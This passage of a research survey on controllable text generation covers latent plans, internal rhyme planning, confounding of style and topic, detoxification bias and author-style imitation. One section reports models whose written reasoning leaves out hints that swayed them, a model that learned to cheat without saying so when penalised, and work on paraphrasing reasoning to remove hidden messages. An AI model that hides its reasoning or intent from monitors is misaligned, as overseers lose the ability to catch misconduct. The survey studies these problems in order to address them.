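| No global variable | 70.5% | 4.2% |
| No local variables | 42.3% | 20.9% |

Most of the variety in wording comes from the local variables. The global variable affects the content more. Without it, the plans included 94.4% of the listed features on average, compared with 98.4% for the full model.

This comes close to separating content from style, since a user could in principle keep the groups and redraw the local variables. But the local variables have no labels, so a user can't pick a value that makes the text formal or cheerful. Shao and colleagues generated ten texts from each of 100 lists, and raters gave the texts an average of 4.27 out of 5 as advertisements. Those ratings don't show whether two wordings of one plan state the same facts.

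### Posterior collapse

A decoder can learn to ignore the plan altogether. Researchers call this posterior collapse because the encoder's posterior distribution $q(z \mid x)$ becomes the same for every text.

The training formula gives little benefit for using $z$. Suppose that half of all kettle reviews are complaints and half are praise. Recording in $z$ which kind a review is adds a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. Knowing the kind makes the words easier to predict, but it reduces the prediction loss by at most 0.69 on average, because a good decoder can infer the kind once it reaches "rubbish" or "brilliant". A decoder that predicts well from the earlier words therefore gains nothing overall from the plan.

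Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) ran into this problem in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, which introduced one of the first variational autoencoders for text. In nearly all their training runs, the second term of the formula fell to zero. Early in training $z$ is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to rely on the previous words. Storing information in $z$ then adds a penalty without improving the decoder's predictions, so the encoder learns to store none.

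They tried two remedies. One was to set the weight of the charge to zero at first and raise it gradually to one. The other was to hide some of the previous words from the decoder, so that it needed the plan. Even then, the gains were small:

| Decoder | Loss per sentence without a latent variable | Loss with one | Part of that loss due to the charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the previous words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
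| Sees no previous words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

The latent variable helped only when the decoder was too weak to write well. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) lists further remedies, including letting the model store a small amount of information without penalty. According to *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019), collapse is especially common with text, and gradually raising the weight often doesn't prevent it. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) recommends combining the gradual increase with the penalty-free allowance, citing a 2019 comparison that found this the most effective fix.

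Shao and colleagues also raised the weight gradually and added a loss for predicting which words each sentence contains. Training the planner on groupings that a program had extracted from real advertisements was a further safeguard, because it gave the global variable something to predict besides the words. However, this required extracted plans, which latent variables can otherwise avoid.

A collapsed model can still write fluent text, so a user would discover the problem only by changing $z$ and finding that the text didn't change with it.

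### A path from the first sentence to the last

Time Control, from Wang, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Language modeling via stochastic processes*, represents a document as a path through the latent space, with one point per sentence. The path is a Brownian bridge, a random walk with both ends fixed. If it runs from $z_0$ to $z_T$, the point at step $t$ follows a bell curve:

$$p(z_t \mid z_0, z_T) = \mathcal{N}\left(\Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big) z_0 + \frac{t}{T}\, z_T,\; \frac{t(T - t)}{T}\right)$$

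The first expression is the average position, which moves steadily from the start to the end. The second is the variance. On a ten-step path, it is 0.9 one step from either end and 2.5 in the middle, so the text is least constrained there.

The encoder learns from three sentences taken in order from one document. Training moves the middle sentence towards its expected place on the path between the other two, and moves sentences from other documents away from that place. The decoder isn't involved in this training, so it can't cause the encoder to stop storing information. Afterwards, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write each sentence from its point on the path and the preceding text.

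Time Control's points record sentence order. Given two sentences ten apart in a conversation about finding a restaurant, a simple classifier using these points could tell which came first 89.1% of the time, compared with 75.6% using GPT-2's activations.

But the decoder doesn't seem to need the path. After publication, Wang and colleagues found that their code had repeated the path's first point for every sentence when generating text, instead of following the path. They corrected the paper and compared the two methods by forcing the models to write past the natural end of a document. The table shows how far section lengths (here, the lengths of speakers' turns) departed from normal. For Time Control, it gives the best result from three sizes of latent space.

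| Method | Restaurant conversations | Cinema-ticket conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 trained on the same texts | 81.7% | 108.5% |
| Time Control, following the path | 21.5% | 53.5% |
| Time Control, repeating the first point | 8.6% | 30.2% |

No method was consistently best at keeping sections in the right order, the task a path should help with most. Wang and colleagues suspect that training with these points makes the decoder more stable, whichever points it receives later. The latent variable therefore helps here, but there is little sign that it works as a plan.

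A follow-up, *Dialogue Planning via Brownian Bridge Stochastic Process for Goal-directed Proactive Dialogue* (2023), describes a system that samples a path from the current conversation to a target and has BART turn it into a readable dialogue plan. Later work on latent variables includes *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, in which Zhang (2026) tries to arrange the latent space so that moving the point that represents a sentence changes one part of its meaning, for example from "water" to "something".

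### Content fed into the middle layers

*CoCon* (Chan, Ong and colleagues, 2020) takes the content from the user as ordinary text and converts it into activations. It uses a frozen GPT-2 with 24 layers, the first seven of which process both the prompt and the content. An added trained layer then lets each position in the new text take information from the content's keys and values, and the remaining 17 layers finish the prediction.

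The training needs no labels. Chan and colleagues took short passages written by GPT-2 and cut each in two. The added layer received the second half as content and learned to help GPT-2 use it to continue the first half. To prevent simple copying, they hid the token that GPT-2 had to predict next.

In use, the prompt and the content usually come from different texts. Chan and colleagues therefore added a round trip to the training:

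1. The model continues the opening of text B, using the end of text A as content.
2. It then continues the opening of text A, using its own output from the first step as content.
3. Training rewards it for recovering the original end of text A.

Without the round trip, perplexity rose from 70.8 to 150.8.

CoCon can also control attributes by treating them as content. The user feeds in "is perfect" to get a positive text, or "scientist" to get a science text. The last row of the table adds a GPT-2 passage as a second piece of content. Classifiers evaluated the results.

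| Method | On topic | Right sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| PPLM with reranking | 61.3% | 96.7% |
| CTRL | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| CoCon, attribute only | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| CoCon, attribute and passage | 46.2% | 85.6% |

Adding the passage nearly halved the share of texts on the requested topic. But when people compared the two CoCon versions of the topic texts, they judged those generated with the passage to be similar to it 62% of the time, compared with 41% for those generated without it. The attribute and the content affect the same activations, so combining them weakens the effect of each.

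The output often keeps vocabulary from the content input but loses its claim. Chan and colleagues combined "scientist" and "is perfect" with a fragment in which officials predict that there could be 5,800 submerged. In the output, film makers speculate about "a perfect match" and up to 500 kilograms of clay being thrown onto the ocean. The output retains a prediction and a reference to water, but not the officials or the number.

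### Plans that nobody asked for

An ordinary language model has no planning component, but training might lead it to form plans in its activations. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on rhyming verse in a 2025 article for the Transformer Circuits Thread. According to Anthropic's summary, they had guessed that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku would write mostly word by word and find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

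Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". To follow what happened inside the network, they broke its activations down into features, patterns that each correspond roughly to one idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then changed these features and let the model continue. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports another case, in which they suppressed the rhyme itself.

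| Change to the activations | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "His hunger was a powerful habit" |
| Suppress the rhyme with "it" | The line ends in "jaguar" |

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted other features for making comparisons, which led to "like a", and without them the comparison disappeared. Making the change anywhere other than the line break had no effect on the last word. Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a line about moonlight, injecting "green" moved the scene to a meadow.

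The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. When it does plan, the verse form helps determine the content. The model selects "rabbit" or "habit" to fit the rhyme before it determines what the line will say about the man's hunger.

### How general internal planning is

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation, in which a model picks the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line. A model counts as planning only if a representation of the later word is active early and affects the words leading up to it. Three studies from 2026 tested for planning in models with public weights, and their findings differ on how common it is.

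In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found planning in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They computed steering vectors from the average difference between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added a vector at a single position near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. One model continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

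Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more sceptical in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They studied the Qwen-3 models, starting with phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when needed. Features for "accountant" were active beforehand, and turning them off made "an" less likely.

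In couplets, steering the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the steered lines led up to that rhyme no better than the original lines did. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the steered and original lines and had the steered model complete them. It reached the new rhyme equally often from both. The largest model sometimes planned a short phrase, such as "in the night", but rarely a whole line.

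Maar and colleagues instead removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in that word. It restored the original rhyme more often than chance. But a model that improvised as far as "bathed in a golden" would also pass this test, because those words make "light" likely even if the model had not planned it.

The position of the change matters too. Steering on the last word of the first line may only alter the sound that the model later attends to, which doesn't require a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared that position with the line break. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, up to 63% of the lines in Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme. Almost none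 did in the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, though changing the rhyme word itself worked well. So most of these models have information about the rhyme at the line break but don't use it there.

There was even less evidence of planning in ordinary prose. Ma and Rui trained classifiers to predict a model's later words from its current activations, but eight tokens ahead the classifiers did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The kind of planning seen in verse may therefore be limited to places where a later word is tightly constrained. The experiments concern single words, and they don't show whether larger models plan the argument of an essay. Hanna and Ameisen also caution that being able to predict later text doesn't prove the model planned it. For example, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable without any planning.

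### Editing the plan to see whether the text follows

The most direct way to test whether a text follows its plan is to edit the plan, keep all other inputs the same, and check whether the text changes to match. Parts of the text unrelated to the edit should stay the same.

Checking only that the plan and the text agree is a weaker test than editing the plan. Sentences from Shao and colleagues' model expressed 95.2% of the features assigned to them, but the decoder also received the full list of features, so the plan and the text could agree without the plan causing the text. Editing the plan removes this doubt. When a user deleted a question about extinct dogs from one of Narayan and colleagues' blueprints, the dogs disappeared from the text. Wang and colleagues' accidental experiment was also an edit. It replaced a whole path with one repeated point, and the text got no worse.

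The most widely used written plans today come from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested how much this thinking affects the answer by replacing single sentences with ones of different meaning and letting the model continue many times. The final answer depended on the written reasoning, but unevenly. A few sentences had a large effect, and these were often the ones that set out what to do next.

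The reasoning can still leave out what decided the answer. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning to justify it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated this kind of test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put a hint in each question, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

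A comment under *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post on the Alignment Forum, compares faked reasoning to the way the model plans rhymes. The model settles on the number that a calculation should reach and then finds steps that get there, just as it settles on "rabbit" and then writes the line. In such cases, the answer is the real plan, and the model writes the reasoning to fit it. Editing a sentence of the reasoning might still change the answer, so a written plan may be incomplete even if it passes the edit test.

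A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. It described carrying the one, as taught in school. Internally, it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately, then combined the two.

### Separate models for planning and writing

People can supervise a model by reading its plans only if the plans are frank. Training can make them less so, because people tend to reward answers that sound confident and agreeable. When one network writes both the reasoning and the answer, a tendency learned for the answer can spread to the reasoning.

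In November 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed using separate models for reasoning and answering in an online post, *Why Don't We Just... Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?* One model, the "Shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, writes the reasoning. A second model, the "Face", reads it and writes the answer the user sees. A third model rewords the reasoning before the Face reads it, to remove any signals hidden in the choice of words. The people or programs grading the answer don't see the reasoning, so training should push the Face to sound good without teaching the Shoggoth tact or flattery. An overseer can then check whether the Face misled a user by comparing its answer with the reasoning.

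In the notation used for planning systems, the Shoggoth is $p_\phi(z \mid u)$ and the Face is $p_\psi(x \mid z, u)$, with separate weights $\phi$ and $\psi$. One objection follows from how the planner learns. If its training uses any reward $R(x)$ that depends on the final text, reinforcement learning changes its weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(z \mid u)\big]$$

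Training makes plans more likely if they lead to well-rewarded texts, even though no grader has read the plans. Suppose a plan contains a note that the evidence for a claim is weak, and the Face repeats it in the text. If graders prefer confident answers, the planner will learn to leave the note out. To avoid this, developers have to reward the planner only for qualities like correctness, which is difficult for essays or advice because there is no answer to check.

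Later experiments support both the worry and part of the remedy. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that when they penalised a model for stating in its reasoning that it meant to cheat, it learned to cheat without saying so. This was an argument for penalising only the output, but Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that doing so can also make the reasoning less revealing. They identified two causes: shared weights, which they addressed by using separate models for reasoning and output, and the indirect reward in the formula above, which they addressed by applying the penalty only to the output's words. With these changes, they got a better combination of task performance and readable reasoning than with ordinary training.

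The split may also make the writing less accurate, as it did when Narayan and colleagues used separate models for the blueprint and the text. Their models were much weaker than current ones, and they weren't testing oversight, so the loss of accuracy could be smaller today.

The other main objection is that the plan may not be readable. Pressure to be efficient could push a planner into shorthand that only the Face can decode. Rewording the plan should help, because a private code rarely survives a paraphrase. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing could reduce the hidden information to about three bits per kilobyte of text, even with the best codes they tried. But rewording can't recover a reason missing from the plan, and a planner's activations can determine its answer before it writes the first word.

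## Why content and style do not come apart cleanly

In all three families of methods, asking for a style tends to change the content as well. One cause is that people write about different things in different styles, and a model trained on their text learns this connection.

### How a request for a style changes the topic

Suppose a collection has 1,000 texts on two topics, half of them formal and half casual:

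| | Legal | Food | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Casual | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Write $s$ for the style and $k$ for the topic. A model that has learned this collection perfectly responds to a request for style $s$ with

$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_k p(k \mid s)\; p(x \mid k, s)$$

Since 450 of the 500 formal texts are legal, asking for "formal" gives legal text 90% of the time. A control that changed only the style would leave the topics in their overall proportions:

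$$\sum_k p(k)\; p(x \mid k, s)$$

Half of the collection is legal, so half of the formal output would be too. The formulas differ only in the weight on each topic, $p(k \mid s)$ or $p(k)$, so a model can write formal legal text and formal food text equally well and still produce the wrong mix of topics. Training with control codes teaches the model to approximate $p(x \mid s)$, which helps explain why CTRL's two knife samples had no events in common.

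Plug-and-play steering has the same fault, even with perfect components. Suppose the frozen model reproduces the collection exactly and the attribute model never misjudges formality. By Bayes' rule, the steered output follows

$$\frac{p(x)\, p(s \mid x)}{p(s)} = \frac{p(x, s)}{p(s)} = p(x \mid s)$$

This is the distribution that gives 90% legal text. A better classifier or a more exact sampler would only reproduce it more faithfully.

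Strong steering can make the imbalance worse. Suppose the opening words of a text reveal its topic but not yet its style, and "The defendant" gets a formality score of 0.9 while "The soup" gets 0.1. If the frozen model writes legal and food openings equally often, multiplying their probabilities by these scores makes 90% of the openings legal. Steering more strongly, by squaring the scores, makes 99% of them legal. PPLM's chickenpox sample may have a similar cause, since disease is a more common subject in negative text than in positive text.

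The two formulas agree if the input already fixes the topic, which is why FUDGE could make a translation slightly more formal without losing its meaning. But $k$ can stand for anything the input doesn't specify, including facts and events. Even when a prompt is about a kettle, the style may influence whether the kettle works in the generated text.

### Selecting a style or setting it

*A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation* (Hu and Li, 2022) treats this as a problem of causal inference. The distribution $p(x \mid s)$ describes the texts someone would find by selecting those with a given style, such as formal ones. The distribution $p(x \mid do(s))$ describes the texts that would result if someone set the style without regard to the topic. The topic is a confounder here because it influences both the style and the text.

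If the topics are known, reweighting the texts can remove the confounder's effect. Each text with style $s$ and topic $k$ gets the weight $p(s)/p(s \mid k)$. In the example, that is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a formal legal text and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a formal food text. The 50 formal food texts then have the same total weight as the 450 formal legal ones, which balances the topics but also gives any oddities in those 50 texts a large effect.

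Real confounders are rarely this easy to observe. Hu and Li give the example of a restaurant review, where the restaurant's popularity and the customer's tastes affect both the rating and what the review says. They represent such influences with a latent variable $z$, which their model infers from the text and a few measurable clues, such as the type of food. The model then draws $z$ independently of the requested attribute and generates new text from both.

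At first, this model tended to ignore the attribute because $z$ already contained it. Hu and Li therefore had the model rewrite training texts with the attribute reversed. They rewarded it when a classifier recognised the new attribute, when the rewrite gave nearly the same $z$ as the original, and when $z$ still predicted the confounder's label, where one was available.

They tested the method on 510,000 Yelp reviews, selected so that 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of other reviews were negative. Fewer than 2% of the reviews were labeled with the type of business. Classifiers checked 10,000 texts from each model. The "usual category" is restaurants for positive texts and other businesses for negative ones, so if 50% of texts fell in their usual category, sentiment would no longer be affecting the category.

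| Model | Right sentiment | Usual category for that sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with sentiment labels | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| Trained with sentiment and category labels | 80.3% | 78.9% |
| GeDi | 80.9% | 74.3% |
| Causal model, rewarded only for sentiment | 91.1% | 89.2% |
| Full causal model | 96.3% | 59.8% |

Rewarding only the sentiment improved control but tied sentiment more closely to category. A developer who measured only control effectiveness would have missed the stronger link. The full model removed most of the link between sentiment and category. People who read 100 of its texts agreed, finding the right sentiment in 97% and the usual category in 56%.

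In a similar test on biographies, where gender went with certain occupations 95% of the time, the match fell from 84.7% to 62.4%. But perplexity rose from 17.0 to 32.0, and people rated the text slightly less fluent than text from a model trained with both labels.

The method depends on assumptions that a developer can't fully check. The latent variable has to capture everything that links the attribute to the rest of the text, and someone has to know which clues to label. The training data also needs examples of the unusual combinations. If nobody had written a casual legal text, a model couldn't learn what one looks like from reweighted data. Finally, the topic has to influence the style and not the reverse. The formula doesn't account for a writer who leaves out an accusation to be polite, because the style then determines the content.

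### Why unlabelled text is not enough

Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to have models learn to separate content from style using unlabeled data. The goal is a "disentangled" representation, which stores each underlying factor separately, so that changing one factor changes only one part of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such a representation from unlabeled data is impossible without further assumptions.

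A simple case shows why. Suppose that two hidden numbers generate every text: $z_1$ for formality and $z_2$ for topic, on a scale from food to law. They are independent and follow the same bell curve. Now define two other numbers:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model that draws them, converts them back to the original pair and writes the text will produce the same texts with the same probabilities as a model that draws the original pair. But raising $u_1$ makes a text both more formal and more about law. No one can tell from the texts alone which pair is right.

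Locatello and colleagues' theorem extends this beyond bell curves. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density have infinitely many such scrambled versions, in which every new number depends on every original factor. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" also reports results from more than 12,000 models trained on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without labels. The experiments don't cover text, but the paper's theorem doesn't depend on the kind of data.

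The theorem leaves open whether a reasonable assumption about language would make it possible to recover content and style separately. Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, propose that style affects less of a text than content does. Changing the tense of a sentence, for example, mostly changes its verbs. They prove that if this holds, and if content and style don't affect exactly the same parts of the text, a model can recover both without paired examples or style labels, even when style depends on content. The proof also requires that text be a smooth, reversible function of the hidden variables that represent content and style.

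The assumption suits tense better than it suits formality or an author's voice, which can affect nearly every word. Yan and colleagues also count a diner's opinion of a dish as style, so their method could separate content from style by their definition and still turn a complaint into praise.

### What pairs of texts add

Pairs of texts with the same content and different styles remove the ambiguity more directly. In the example with two hidden numbers, a casual and a formal version of one text have the same $z_2$ but differ in $z_1$, $u_1$ and $u_2$. A model trained to extract whatever stays the same within each pair will therefore find the topic rather than a mixture.

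von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a general version of this for images, where a program makes the pairs by cropping or recolouring a picture. Under their conditions, a model recovers all of the shared content, though possibly on a different scale, even when the style depends on the content.

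The people who pair sentences for a parallel corpus also decide what counts as content. If a formality corpus pairs "Come and sit!" with "Please consider taking a seat", a model trained on it will learn to treat the difference between an order and a suggestion as style.

*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, August 2026) tested what pairs add, using very short reviews such as "This pumpkin is fabulous and glorious." Each review was about a food or a drink and was positive or negative, with every combination equally likely. The item counted as content and the adjectives as style.

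They first examined two existing style embeddings, meant to represent a text's style without its content. They then trained their own system to split an ordinary text embedding into a content part and a style part. It had three main objectives:

- Texts with the same content should have the same content part.
- Texts with the same style should have the same style part.
- The two parts together should be enough to rebuild the original embedding.

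Wibisono and Wang prove that a system separates content from style if it meets all three requirements perfectly and content and style are independent. Matching content makes the content part ignore style, matching style makes the style part ignore content, and rebuilding the original prevents the system from discarding information. They then trained classifiers to guess each label from each representation, where random guessing would be right half the time.

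| Representation | Guesses food or drink | Guesses positive or negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StyleDistance, an existing style embedding | 97% | 100% |
| An earlier style embedding | 96% | 100% |
| New system, style part | 52% | 100% |
| New system, content part | 100% | 53% |

The existing embeddings contained almost complete information about the content, and training on pairs removed it. But this was close to an ideal case, with two topics, two sentiments and no correlation between them. Recombining the two parts also only approximated the original text. In the rebuilt versions, the pumpkin was "amazing and wonderful", which is close to the original, but the "forgettable and lifeless" tempeh was "unpleasant and unattractive", which is a different complaint.

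The method failed when Wibisono and Wang tried it on 20,000 news headlines. They used a language model to pair each headline with a paraphrase and with a headline about university life that had the same grammar. The system learned to treat grammatical structure as style. One of its rewrites of a headline about West Australians boasting of their plentiful lettuce was "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians."

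A third test, on invented restaurant reviews, worked reasonably well on average. The rewrites usually kept the restaurant, the dish and the verdict. One of the failures described a place that "serves an exquisite Pad Thai terribly". The system had taken "exquisite" from the review whose style it was copying.

### Detoxification and minority groups

Removing toxic language is one of the main practical uses of attribute control, and it shows what happens when an attribute correlates with a topic or dialect in the training data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text. They scored every document with an automatic toxicity detector and trained each filtered model only on documents that scored below a threshold.

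| Highest toxicity score allowed | Documents kept | Harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Loss on the least toxic text | Loss on the most toxic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering made the models worse at predicting text in general and, as intended, toxic text in particular. But it harmed predictions of other text unevenly. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. The loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted those better than sentences about European Americans. It also rose more for tweets in African-American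 English, which the unfiltered model already predicted poorly, than for tweets in white-aligned English.

The toxicity detector was part of the problem, because after strong detoxification, most of the continuations it scored as very likely toxic were harmless according to human raters. Among the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in four methods applied to GPT-2: further training on harmless text, PPLM, GeDi, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities.

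Xu and colleagues compared perplexity on tweets in African-American English with perplexity on equivalents in white-aligned English. Plain GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the African-American English versions. As they increased the strength of GeDi's steering, the ratio rose to almost 400.

Crowd workers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with plain GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods made the text less toxic. But after prompts in African-American English, every detoxified model tended to change the subject, and text quality fell further than after the other prompts. Training the methods on news-site comments and testing them on tweets may have caused some of the overall quality loss, but that doesn't readily explain the difference between dialects.

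Xu and colleagues trace the bias to two features of the labelled data. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those groups appear unusually often in toxic text. Annotators who don't know African-American English also tend to misjudge it as toxic. Reweighting could correct the first problem, which is the same imbalance in $p(k \mid s)$ with a group in place of a topic, but it would not correct the misjudged labels. Welbl and colleagues think better classifiers might avoid the trade-off. These experiments also used models far smaller than current ones.

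### Controlling two qualities at once

Styles can also interfere with each other. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (January 2026), Labroo, Sheth and colleagues asked three language models to write texts with a set level of some quality, from 0 to 4. They then had GPT-4.1 rank the texts by comparing them in pairs. A correlation of 1 between the requested and judged order means perfect control, and 0 means none.

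They added a second quality to the instruction, kept it at a fixed level, and repeated the test. They paired humour with persuasiveness and clarity with politeness because people can easily tell the qualities in each pair apart. Each cell below gives the correlation for 75 story openings, first with one quality alone and then with its partner added.

| Quality | Llama, 11 billion parameters | Gemma, 12 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
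| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humour | 0.81, 0.36 | 0.95, 0.81 | 0.92, 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.80, 0.59 | 0.97, 0.69 | 0.93, 0.85 |
| Clarity | 0.45, −0.01 | 0.92, 0.35 | 0.89, 0.74 |
| Politeness | 0.84, 0.71 | 0.98, 0.86 | 0.96, 0.95 |

Control weakened in every case, though Qwen lost little on humour and politeness. Letting the second quality vary at random usually weakened control a little further. A longer instruction may simply be harder to follow, so the results don't show that the models store these qualities together. Some of the conflict may also come from the qualities themselves, since both affect what the text says. A joke takes up space that a persuasive text would use to give a reason.

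*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) found that asking for replies that were helpful as well as efficient lowered the efficiency score from 53% to 39%. Side effects of this kind persisted when the researchers reversed the order of the requested qualities, so word order doesn't seem to be the cause.

Steering one behaviour by changing a model's activations can also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports significant side effects in 33–50% of the behaviour pairs tested, depending on the model. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, so most were modest. But steering one model's tendency to take the initiative affected 36 other behaviours.

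*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that weak steering sometimes improved qualities it wasn't meant to affect, and that steering the opposite way removed or reversed the improvement. This is evidence that the steering direction itself contains those other qualities, because the direction would not have mattered if any small disturbance could cause the improvement.

### Imitating an author without copying the books

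An author's style is especially hard to separate from content because most authors return to the same subjects. In *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, published in November 2026, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe an author's texts with the same kind of mixture as the formal and casual example. With $C_a$ for what author $a$ tends to write about and $S_a$ for how the author expresses a given content $c$, the probability of a text $t$ is

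$$T_a(t) = \int S_a(t \mid c)\; dC_a(c)$$

A model trained on the author's books learns $T_a$, whereas someone who wants a new story in that style needs $S_a$ alone. The EDITORS method tries to reduce the influence of $C_a$ during training:

1. A language model rewrites the author's passages as plain statements that keep the events and claims but not the style.
2. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, trains on these statements.
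3. A program finds the directions in the model's activations that this adapter uses most, which should mainly represent content.
4. A new adapter trains on the original passages with those directions removed from the activations.

The last step replaces the activations $h$ with $(I - VV^\top)h$, where the columns of $V$ are the directions to remove. This subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along those directions.

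Wang and colleagues compared how well five systems imitated 30 authors while following a short description of the passage's content. They scored style with six authorship classifiers and used two language models to check whether the text kept the requested content. BLEU here compares the output with the author's books, so a high score suggests copying.

| System | Style match | Requested content kept | BLEU |
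| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, by instruction | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| StoryTrans, a story rewriter | 13.4 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| ASTRAPOP, a rewriter trained with rewards | 46.0 | 3.7 | 27.1 |
| StyleTunedLM, trained directly on the books | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

No system did best on every measure. GPT-4 kept the content almost perfectly but rarely sounded like the author. StyleTunedLM sounded more like the author but copied far more. EDITORS had the best style match but lost nearly a third of the content score.

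Changes to EDITORS show how easily copied content can be mistaken for style. Starting the final adapter from one already trained on the books barely changed the style score, at 54.1, but lowered the content score to 39.2 and raised BLEU to 45.6. Removing 16 directions instead of 4 had the opposite effect, raising the content score from 54.7 to 69.5 and lowering BLEU from 29.4 to 25.1.

The style scores may partly reflect subject matter, because the six classifiers learned from the authors' real texts. Four of the classifiers also used the EDITORS method themselves, which further weakens the scores as evidence. All six attributed one passage to the American novelist Hamlin Garland. It was supposed to be about a stranded group working together to survive, but it added two shrewd Canadians and a narrator who had been a tramp.

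### When style should depend on content

Removing all content from a representation of style isn't always useful. StyleDistance, which still revealed whether a review was about food or drink, identified the right author among 30 only 11.7% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests. EDITORS, which removes only part of the content, did so 82.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that aggressive separation discards information that helps identify an author. Locatello and colleagues likewise found no evidence in their image experiments that more disentangled representations made later tasks easier to learn.

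Yan and colleagues argue that an edit should preserve the natural connection between content and style. For example, people praise a meal with words like "tasty" and a film with words like "thrilling", but a system that treated content and style as independent might call a soup "thrilling". Their model therefore generates style from the content plus a random component, and an edit changes only the random component.

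This is compatible with the causal formula's separation of content and style. The factor $p(x \mid k, s)$ lets the wording depend on both topic and style, so formal writing about food can use different language from a formal contract. The formula only prevents the requested style from influencing which topic appears. Users may sometimes want that influence. For example, someone who asks for a horror story that begins with a knife probably expects a character to be hurt with it.

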